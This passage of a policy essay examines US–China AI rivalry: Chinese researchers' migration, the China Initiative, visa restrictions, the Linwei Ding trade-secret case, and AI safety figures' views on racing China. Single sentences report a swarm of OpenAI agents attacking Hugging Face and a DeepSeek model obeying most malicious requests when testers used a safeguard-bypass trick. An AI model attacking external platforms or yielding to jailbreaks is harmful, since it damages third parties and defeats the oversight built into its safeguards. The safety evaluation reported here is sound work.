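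Most established Chinese-origin researchers have stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, and a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 87 per cent from that rate. The count also doesn't measure whether those who stayed feel watched, or how much each departure matters. One of the ten who moved to Chinese institutions was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, now among China's leading developers of freely available models.

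The change is much clearer among researchers who might once have come to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37 per cent of the researchers with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions in 2019. In 2025 nearly 70 per cent had remained in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. American hostility may have deterred some of them from leaving. But Chinese companies and universities can also now offer work at the front of the field, which they rarely could ten years ago, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

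Many of DeepSeek's researchers built their careers without going to America. The Hoover Institution traced the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers and found that over half had never held an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China afterwards. These figures don't measure how many Chinese researchers leave America, because the sample includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers.

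### The attempt to revive the China Initiative

Republicans in Congress have tried more than once to bring the programme back. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, named after the Party instead of the country. The bill failed in the Senate, which Democrats then controlled. Asia Times reported that Senator Rick Scott reintroduced it in February 2025, saying that Biden had ignored at least 60 known cases of Chinese espionage.

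That July the House Appropriations Committee tried to revive the original initiative through the Justice Department's annual budget. Its summary of the bill, *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), listed the "re-establishment of the DOJ China Initiative" under a heading about countering China and keeping "America's competitive edge", directly above an item on investing in AI and other new technologies. The instruction was in the report that accompanied the bill, as two Democratic members of Congress, Chu and Hirono, pointed out in a letter opposing the revival. Such instructions don't have the force of a statute, but agencies usually follow them.

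The committee advanced the package in September 2025 by 34 votes to 28. Committee chairman Tom Cole defended the instruction as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). Eighty-two organisations backed the letter against it, and Congress removed the instruction in January 2026. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credited the campaign by scholars and advocacy groups. Trump signed the spending act on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

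In the summary of its 2027 bill, the committee promises to sustain "research security efforts" and does not list the China Initiative. But the Justice Department set up the initiative without an instruction from Congress and can pursue the same kinds of cases again without one.

### Visas and hiring bans

Proclamation 10043, which Trump issued in 2020 and Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Truthout's *Chinese Students and Scholars Faced Targeting Before Trump. Now It’s Escalating*, an article sympathetic to the students, reports that over a thousand visas have been revoked and argues that officials deliberately left the definition vague.

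In March 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill to deny student visas to all Chinese nationals, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked at least six universities for information about their Chinese students and staff. Truthout objects that the letters portrayed Chinese academics as a "Trojan horse". The committee's chairman applied the phrase to the student visa system, but it still implied that the students were hidden enemies.

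On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields", which presumably include AI. A student's subject is no evidence of what she has done, and a connection to a party with about 100 million members is weak evidence. But within three months Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Asia Times puts enrolment in 2023/24 at 277,398, less than half that number and down 26 per cent from the peak four years earlier.

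Some states have restricted hiring as well. In March 2025 New College of Florida dismissed Kevin Wang, a Chinese professor authorized to work in the United States, under a 2023 state law that restricts hiring from "countries of concern". Later that month a federal judge temporarily blocked those restrictions for international students, according to China Focus' *Fears of a China Initiative Revival Stir Anxiety Among Chinese American Academics*.

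### Reports of a "China Initiative 2.0"

In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told an online panel that the United States was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". According to Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, he described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China, most of which had not led to an indictment. Fisher is now a defence lawyer whose clients have included Gang Chen. He would notice quickly if more frightened scientists were calling him, but his caseload can't give a national figure. NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* reports that Clay Zhu, a Californian lawyer on the same panel, thought officials had moved from criminal prosecution to quieter civil enforcement. If he is right, a count of indictments would miss much of the scrutiny.

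Chinese state media covered the story in July. Science and Technology Daily's *'China Initiative 2.0' Revival Risks Undermine U.S. Innovation* (2026) quotes Fisher and Zhu from the June panel, so it is not independent evidence of an increase. The party-state also benefits when Chinese scientists abroad feel unwelcome. Asia Times reported that two Peking University academics have proposed legal and financial support for those who return. Beijing's interest in the story doesn't make it false, since American lawyers told it first and American courts have records of the prosecutions.

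Most of the known criminal cases concern biology. Federal agents arrested Yunqing Jian, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, in June 2025 over a wheat fungus that prosecutors called a potential agroterrorism weapon. Plant scientists told Science magazine that the strain was already widespread in the United States, according to UDN's *美重啟中國計畫*, a Taiwanese digest of American reporting. Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University spent four months in detention over E. coli material he had brought into the country, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and left under a deportation order. Michael German, a former FBI agent, accused the government of turning ordinary customs violations into national security cases. Showing that nationality made the difference would require knowing how the government treats researchers from other countries who commit similar violations.

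Computer scientists have also come under scrutiny. On 28 March 2025 FBI agents searched two homes belonging to Xiaofeng Wang, a computer security and privacy specialist at Indiana University, and the university reportedly dismissed him and his wife the same day. He had allegedly failed to disclose a Chinese grant from 2017–18. According to China Focus, the couple's lawyer said at the time that neither had been charged. The dismissals show that people can lose their jobs during an investigation before any charge, but not whether ancestry prompted the investigation. Seth reported that Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher at Michigan, died in March 2026 shortly after federal officers had questioned him, though the timing alone does not establish why he died.

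The increase in investigations could also reflect an increase in theft. In July 2025 Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, pleaded guilty to stealing more than 3,600 files on military technology.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI company was at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 he copied confidential material into the notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While still working at Google, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. A colleague scanned his badge at the office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage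 and seven of trade secret theft.

Ding took thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software and networks that connect them, which any country building its own AI industry would want. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't really secret because so many Google employees could open them. On the espionage counts, prosecutors relied partly on his promise, in an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A conviction for economic espionage doesn't require that the foreign government recruited the thief, so Ding could have been convicted even if he acted on his own initiative.

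Ding's case shows that people are wrong to dismiss Chinese theft of AI secrets as a racist fantasy, but it is very poor evidence about his Chinese colleagues. Another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, downloaded about 14,000 files from the company's self-driving car project before he left and later joined Uber. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and Trump pardoned him the following January. Levandowski was born in Brussels, and nobody proposed extra checks on Belgian engineers in response. Theft for a foreign state can do more damage than theft for a rival company, which is a reason to punish it more severely, but that doesn't make a Chinese engineer more likely to steal.

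### Security inside the labs

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically giving them to the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted strict vetting of staff, and eventually government security clearances. He has also said that after he sent OpenAI's board a memo about security, the company's human resources staff told him it was racist to worry about the Party's espionage. OpenAI has denied that it fired him for raising security concerns. If his account is right, the staff took his claim about a government to be about their colleagues.

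The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies were vetting staff and applicants more closely because of fears of Chinese spying. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI had restricted information about sensitive projects to the people working on them and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms.

Many of the stronger security measures apply to everyone, wherever they were born. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, advised labs to keep fewer copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), give fewer people access to them and watch for misuse by insiders. Similar controls on Google's chip documents would have made it much harder for Ding to copy them over the course of a year.

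Government clearances would affect foreign-born staff far more. Normally only American citizens can hold one, and investigators ask about relatives abroad. A lab that required clearances for all its research would have to move or dismiss its non-citizens, and naturalised researchers with parents in China could expect long delays. The NeurIPS counts don't record citizenship, so they don't show how many of the 35 per cent are non-citizens.

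Writers on lab security can also be unclear about who was responsible for a breach. Metz and Tan call the fear that Chinese nationals will steal company secrets "not unfounded", and their example is a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Ding would have been a much better example, because Metz had reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

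Matt Sheehan, co-author of the Carnegie study, argues that the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. He may well be right, but the comparison is hard to make because undetected theft can't be counted. A lab can reduce the risk and still get the benefits by limiting what the people it hires can access.

### Yao Shunyu leaves Anthropic

In October 2025 Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, published a blog post explaining why he had left Anthropic for Google. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI for Tencent.) One reason was that Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," he wrote, as quoted by Metz and Tan. He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statements too, but he saw no way to stay. He said the statements accounted for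 about 40 per cent of his decision.

Yao's post is unusually direct evidence that talk about China can lead a researcher to leave an American lab. He objected to what Anthropic said about his country, and in the quoted passage he did not claim that the company had spied on him, restricted his work or doubted his loyalty. He moved to another American company, so the United States did not lose him. This is also only one case, and Yao was a confident researcher with an excellent alternative. A junior colleague on a temporary visa might have felt the same way and kept quiet.

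### Does race rhetoric cause suspicion?

The China Initiative began four years before ChatGPT made AGI a popular subject in Washington, so AGI rhetoric cannot have started it. Talk of an AI race, which followed China's 2017 AI plan, came early enough to have contributed. But the suspicion predates both kinds of rhetoric, since the Chinese share of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act rose after 2009 and FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi in 2015.

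Race rhetoric may still help to keep such measures going. The House committee presented reviving the China Initiative and investing in AI as parts of one effort to stay ahead of China, and Rubio singled out students in critical fields. Politicians evidently expect this language to win support. But they might have acted the same way without it, since Cole's reason for the revival was technology theft, the same reason Jeff Sessions gave for the initiative in 2018.

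The known defendants in the new enforcement are mostly biologists, and Science and Technology Daily quotes FBI Director Kash Patel describing Xiang's case as a threat to "our economy and food supply". If fear of losing the AI race were the main reason for the enforcement, AI researchers should be prominent among the people charged, though they may be more common among people under investigation without charge. Trump's record also makes it hard to argue that race rhetoric simply leads to suspicion. His administration declared a race for global dominance in AI in July 2025, and in August he offered places to 600,000 Chinese students.

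Ordinary Americans may respond differently from officials. NextShark cites a survey by The Asian American Foundation in which one in five adults said Chinese Americans pose a threat to society. People could have picked up this belief from talk about AI, the pandemic, news of real spies or their parents, and a single poll doesn't show which.

The pandemic offers better evidence that a politician's words can matter. In *Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?*, the economists Andy Cao, Jason Lindo and Jiee Zhong studied reports of anti-Asian incidents around Trump's first "Chinese Virus" tweets in March 2020. Incidents jumped after the tweets, and much more so in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 than in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The economists put the extra rise in the Trump counties at 4,000 per cent, a figure that is so large partly because few incidents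 had been recorded before. The virus was spreading in both kinds of county, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the disease alone. Still, the finding may not carry over to AI race rhetoric, because a president who names a deadly disease after a country sends a much harsher message than a senator who worries about chip exports, and harassing strangers is different from suspecting an engineer of spying.

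A survey experiment could test the AI claim more directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a warning that China may win the AI race, the same warning about Russia, or an article on an unrelated topic. Participants would then rate how much they would trust a Chinese American engineer and a Russian American engineer with sensitive work. If the China warning reduced trust in the Chinese American much more than the Russia warning reduced trust in the Russian American, general wariness of rival countries could not fully explain the difference. A fourth group could read the China warning with "the Chinese Communist Party" in place of "China", to test whether naming the party protects Chinese Americans from suspicion.

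The size of the effect would matter as much as its existence. If a useful warning raised the share of distrustful readers from 20 per cent to 21, that would be a minor drawback, but a rise to 30 per cent would be a strong reason to reword it. Even a large effect might fade within a week. Members of the public don't decide whom to investigate or hire, so no experiment on them can replace the FBI's files or show how often a lab has turned down or restricted a qualified person because of where they were born.

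## How far have AI safety advocates promoted a race with China?

Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because of its "anti-China statements". The company's founders were worried about AI safety and had left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. But other safety advocates regard a race with China as one of the most likely routes to disaster.

The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tegmark has written that the AI safety community has increasingly split into two camps. People in one want to "race to superintelligence safely", because they think somebody will build it anyway and would rather their own side did. People in the other think nobody should race. This split doesn't exactly match attitudes to China, since a researcher can want her company to beat Google without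 having a view about China.

### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei is the most influential person to argue both that AI could escape human control and that democracies must stay ahead of China. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about AI's potential benefits, but in a section on peace and government he proposed an "entente strategy". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build more powerful systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

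The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition than trying to "fight a superior foe". Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy's apparent victory when the Soviet Union collapsed would become lasting. He called the strategy his "current guess" and credited its name to a forthcoming RAND paper.

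His main reason was the danger of dictatorship. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he expected it to improve propaganda and surveillance. Anthropic has since added that dictators have always needed many people to watch and arrest others, and that powerful AI could do much of that work without human help.

Amodei's argument is about types of government, and the same reasoning would apply to Russia. In the section on peace and government, he mentions China by name only once, to say that free trade did not make it more liberal. But he goes beyond self-defence in a January 2026 essay where, according to The Decoder, he wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

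### Chips and time

Amodei has pressed for export controls harder than for any other part of the strategy. After DeepSeek's success, he told ChinaTalk that the company's place near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get. In January 2026, when the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he called such sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is exaggerated, since AI chips, unlike nuclear weapons, have many peaceful uses. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

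Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the clearest version of the argument that a lead helps safety. It argues that when labs are level with their rivals, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lab with a comfortable lead can stop to run tests and still be first. Anthropic thought American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

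Anthropic proposed to reach this goal mostly by limiting China's computing power. Governments would crack down on chip smuggling and distillation, and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad. Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

Anthropic also argued that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. In 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre belongs to one of the two competing governments, but Anthropic also cites an independent assessment, which found that a newer model from Moonshot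 AI refused requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far less often than American models did.

A lead over China doesn't make American labs slow down, though. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and the three could keep racing each other even if DeepSeek were two years behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors and don't cost it sales in China, where it doesn't offer its models. Nvidia, which does lose sales because of the controls, calls them "misguided", Transformer reported.

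Anthropic's wording is careful in some places and loose in others. The company says its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people, and it praises Chinese researchers. It objects that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but also describes the contest as "a race for compute" (computing power). When it complains that Chinese labs have kept close behind American ones, it calls their work "the CCP's AI efforts", which treats private companies as part of the party-state.

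### Slowing down without losing the lead

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the leading labs to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

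China is therefore a possible partner in the plan, but also a limit on it. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the democracies can slow down only so far by themselves before China closes the gap.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but whether American labs can take that time without falling behind depends heavily on the size of their lead. If they were six months ahead and took a year longer than planned to reach a certain level, a Chinese lab that kept to its own schedule would get there six months before them. To gain the full year or two, the United States would have to lengthen its lead first, which is one purpose of the chip controls, or persuade China to slow down too. If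 Anthropic is right that Chinese labs keep up partly by distilling American models, American labs would lose less of their lead by slowing down, because Chinese labs would have less to copy.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has asserted more than demonstrated that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume the United States would still control it. Amodei can reply that the extra time is for learning how to control it. That reply depends on labs spending the time on safety, which is why his outside evaluators matter.

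Amodei has changed his view of how fast AI should advance more than his view of China. In 2024 he proposed that a coalition gain an advantage partly by "scaling quickly", and in 2026 he wanted slower progress with the United States still ahead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, dismissed the new plan as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance.

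### The people behind the 2022 chip controls

Other people concerned with catastrophic risk were pressing for chip controls well before Amodei published his essays. Lu based Transformer's article about the race story on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The article cites a Wired report that traced the key work on the controls to several people whose careers overlapped at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

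Jason Matheny is the clearest link to the safety movement. He researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then founded CSET, sat on the NSCAI, worked in the White House and became head of RAND. In 2020 he urged Congress to work with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer also names Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both later advised the White House on technology.

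CSET and RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

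Some of these people remain close to Amodei. He thanked Matheny for comments on his June 2026 essay, and Chhabra now works for Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Communist Party close the gap. He also complained that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

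Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. The basic facts are more credible because a publication trying to please its funder would probably have left the foundation out of this story. Lu and Hashim, who edits Transformer, may still have judged the foundation's motives more kindly than an outsider would.

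The careers and grants are good evidence that people from the safety movement had access to the officials who made the decision, but weaker evidence that the controls would not have happened otherwise. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the best chipmaking machines. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who did not come from the safety movement, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The CSET group may have brought the controls about sooner or improved their design, but Washington was moving in that direction anyway.

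Supporters of the controls also had different motives. Some people who feared an AI catastrophe liked them because they would slow China without directly speeding up American labs, whereas a subsidy for American AI would add to the danger. Others simply wanted the United States to win. Views within CSET also differed. In June 2023 Helen Toner, a CSET director who was then also on OpenAI's board, argued with two co-authors in Foreign Affairs that Washington was overestimating Chinese AI and could regulate American companies without losing the lead.

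### Safety advocates against racing

Tegmark replied to Amodei's 2024 essay within weeks in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He says that some people privately call the entente strategy "crush China", and he argues that it is against American national security interests whatever one's ethics or politics. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control an AGI, so building one first would only put the coalition in a position to lose control of it first.

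Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had taken a similar position in Time magazine in March 2023. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, and he wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. He also wrote that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". A safety advocate can therefore reject a race with China and still favour very forceful measures, as long as those measures apply to every country.

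Some of the best-known attacks on the race narrative have come from people who share Amodei's fear of losing control of AI. In November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, accused "China hawks" of manufacturing an arms race. He was responding to a congressional commission's call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Oliver Sourbut, who objected to the Center for AI Safety's loose use of "China", is an AI safety researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

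### Opinion among effective altruists

Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have provided much of AI safety's money and staff. In 2022 Scott Alexander, a blogger many of them read, called China the biggest problem for anyone who hoped to slow AI by regulation, since American rules would not bind China. He thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach, though he conceded it might be easier than making a superhuman AI safe.

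Two years later, effective altruists discussing the subject online remembered that period differently. One thought that "we need to beat China" had been the mainstream view just before ChatGPT came out and had since become less common. Another had never found it common. A third believed that people adopted it after moving to Washington, where it is hard to be taken seriously if you say that AI will be enormously powerful but that there is no hurry to beat China.

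If the third person is right, the movement's policy staff could be much more hawkish than its other members, and members of Congress would then hear mostly from the hawks. But these are a few people's conflicting impressions. A shift away from racing since 2022 is plausible, because ChatGPT and its successors made the danger from American labs seem much closer. To confirm the shift, we would need surveys that asked the same question in 2022 and again later.

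### How the AI ethics critics differ

AI ethics critics would object to the entente strategy even if it made AI perfectly safe. Whittaker and colleagues argued in their introduction for the AI Now Institute that talk of an arms race helps large technology companies expand and protects them from regulation and antitrust cases. When people treat these companies as part of national security, any check on them seems to help China. They also complained that talk of a "values war" between two countries implies that the rest of the world has no values. They see harm already in the technology companies' power and in the hostility that people of Chinese descent face.

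Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, also criticized Amodei's slowdown plan, but he focused on who gets to set the pace rather than on Tegmark's concern, where a race leads. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous. But he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

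Safety critics and AI ethics critics would react very differently to a treaty under which Washington and Beijing let only five licensed companies build advanced AI, slowly and under close supervision by both governments. Many safety critics would be relieved, because nobody would have to cut corners to keep up. AI ethics critics would see two governments and five companies sharing control of a powerful surveillance tool. The groups also differ over racism. Tegmark's argument would be just as strong if the rival were France, whereas McInerney's depends on the history of American fears about Asia.

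Some writers combine both criticisms. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, mocks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while he supplies AI to an American military that has just invaded another country. It also argues that he ignores the security dilemma and that his hostility to China therefore makes the danger he fears more likely. The writer once doubted that AI was very powerful but now worries deeply about the risks Amodei describes.

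### Is the safety community hawkish?

Some of the most powerful AI safety advocates have promoted a race with China. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, and people who had worked on existential risk helped bring about the chip controls. But Tegmark, Yudkowsky, Lovely and Ó hÉigeartaigh are equally part of the AI safety debate, and they oppose a race because they fear catastrophe. Nobody can say which side has more members without a count. Anthropic's China policy can fairly be called hawkish, but it shouldn't be attributed to everyone who worries about losing control of AI.

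Even the safety advocates who are hawkish on China want something different from most of the executives who warn about it. Amodei has called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. Other companies have used China to argue against rules. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In its recommendations for Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for looser copyright rules, among other things. These companies and their investors have promoted the race story for their own reasons, and would probably have done so without the safety movement.

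Safety advocates did contribute one important idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute where Matheny had worked, popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was warning of what could happen if one project, or the AI it had built, became too powerful for anyone else to resist. Officials who adopted the idea after ChatGPT's release treated it as a reason to gain such an advantage before China did.

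## Is China racing to build AGI?

The officials who wanted a decisive strategic advantage for the United States usually assumed that China was after one too. But the statement that China is racing to AGI can mean any of four things:

- Chinese companies want to build AGI.
- The party-state directs them to build it.
- China is investing on the scale that building it would need.
- Leaders in Beijing expect AGI to give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage.

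A speaker can quote DeepSeek's founder to show that Chinese companies want AGI, and the audience may come away believing that Beijing wants it too. The difference matters because a government that wants AGI to subdue its rivals is a problem for those rivals, whereas a company that wants to sell it is mainly a problem for OpenAI and Google.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised the strong form of the race story, in which AI speeds up AI research until the leader's advantage becomes permanent. In passages that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he found it plausible that AI would at some point let the leading country keep its lead indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. But he denied that two countries were competing to do this. He wrote that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win",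 and he found that almost nobody outside the West promoted the strong story. He concluded that it "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

Paul Triolo gives a similar account of its origin in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that in 2021 and 2022, American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

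The story that China is racing to build AGI could be true even if it originated in America. In 1934, most of the public talk about a new German air force came from Britain, because Germany was building one in secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation about who promotes the story is a reason to check it against Chinese plans and budgets, which he also uses as evidence.

There are also exceptions to his "almost entirely". Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, made a strongly race-like comparison in 2023 when he proposed that China treat AGI as it had treated "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme that gave it nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

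### Boasting about DeepSeek

Chinese state media have also described AI as a contest. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how four groups talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1: the US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, users of the American forum Reddit, and users of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

Xinhua, the state news agency, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States. A Xinhuanet article accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry and declared that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. A committee of the US House of Representatives instead saw DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips as evidence of a gap in the controls, and accused Nvidia of skirting them by designing chips just weak enough to sell in China.

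Reddit users mostly discussed what the chips meant for Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so they were less triumphant than Chinese state media.

Liu and Widder's comparison shows that Americans aren't the only ones who talk about AI as a national contest. It is weaker evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was writing about the strong story. Xinhua boasted that a Chinese company had beaten sanctions and built an excellent model, but none of the passages Liu and Widder quote from it is about AGI or permanent dominance. The comparison also covers only one product over a few months, and what state media tell the public may differ from what leaders believe.

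Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". A study of wording can't establish this, since two governments can boast about a competition and also be in one. Their argument that such talk sustains itself is stronger. American export controls led Nvidia to make the H800, a Chinese lab did well with it, and American officials then cited the lab's success as a reason for more controls.

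### What Chinese companies want

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, according to Transformer. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. That September he told Alibaba's annual conference that AGI would be only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In October NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which takes the view that China isn't obviously racing, cites this report as evidence on the other side.

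Alibaba rents out computing power, so Wu had a commercial reason to tell customers that they would soon need much more of it. American executives have the same reason, and few people conclude from it that OpenAI doesn't want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is harder to dismiss as a salesman, because his company gave its models away and his hedge fund funded it. In a July 2024 interview, he named AGI as the goal and said that the American ban on advanced chips was the problem and that money never had been.

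These executives and scientists don't all mean the same thing by AGI. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that labs will reach it by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. Someone who believes this will invest in robots where an American lab would invest in a larger data centre. Still, several of China's leading AI companies do want AGI, so critics who say that "China" is not racing should specify that they mean the government.

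### What the party-state has asked for

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 is China's most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Its targets are for adoption, with AI devices and agents meant to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and to cope with an ageing, shrinking population.

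AGI appears in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The verb "explore" is cautious, and the plural "paths" suggests that the planners have not settled on a method. The standard Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a machine that matches human experts or merely a model that can do many jobs. Analysts who count every use of the term as a plan for AGI will therefore find too many such plans, but they could miss a real one if they assume the term never means human-level AI.

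The phrase predates 2026. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of general artificial intelligence and to its risks. The Beijing city government also backs Zhu's institute. The party-state therefore funds some AGI research and has encouraged more, but that is very different from ordering the country's companies to build AGI.

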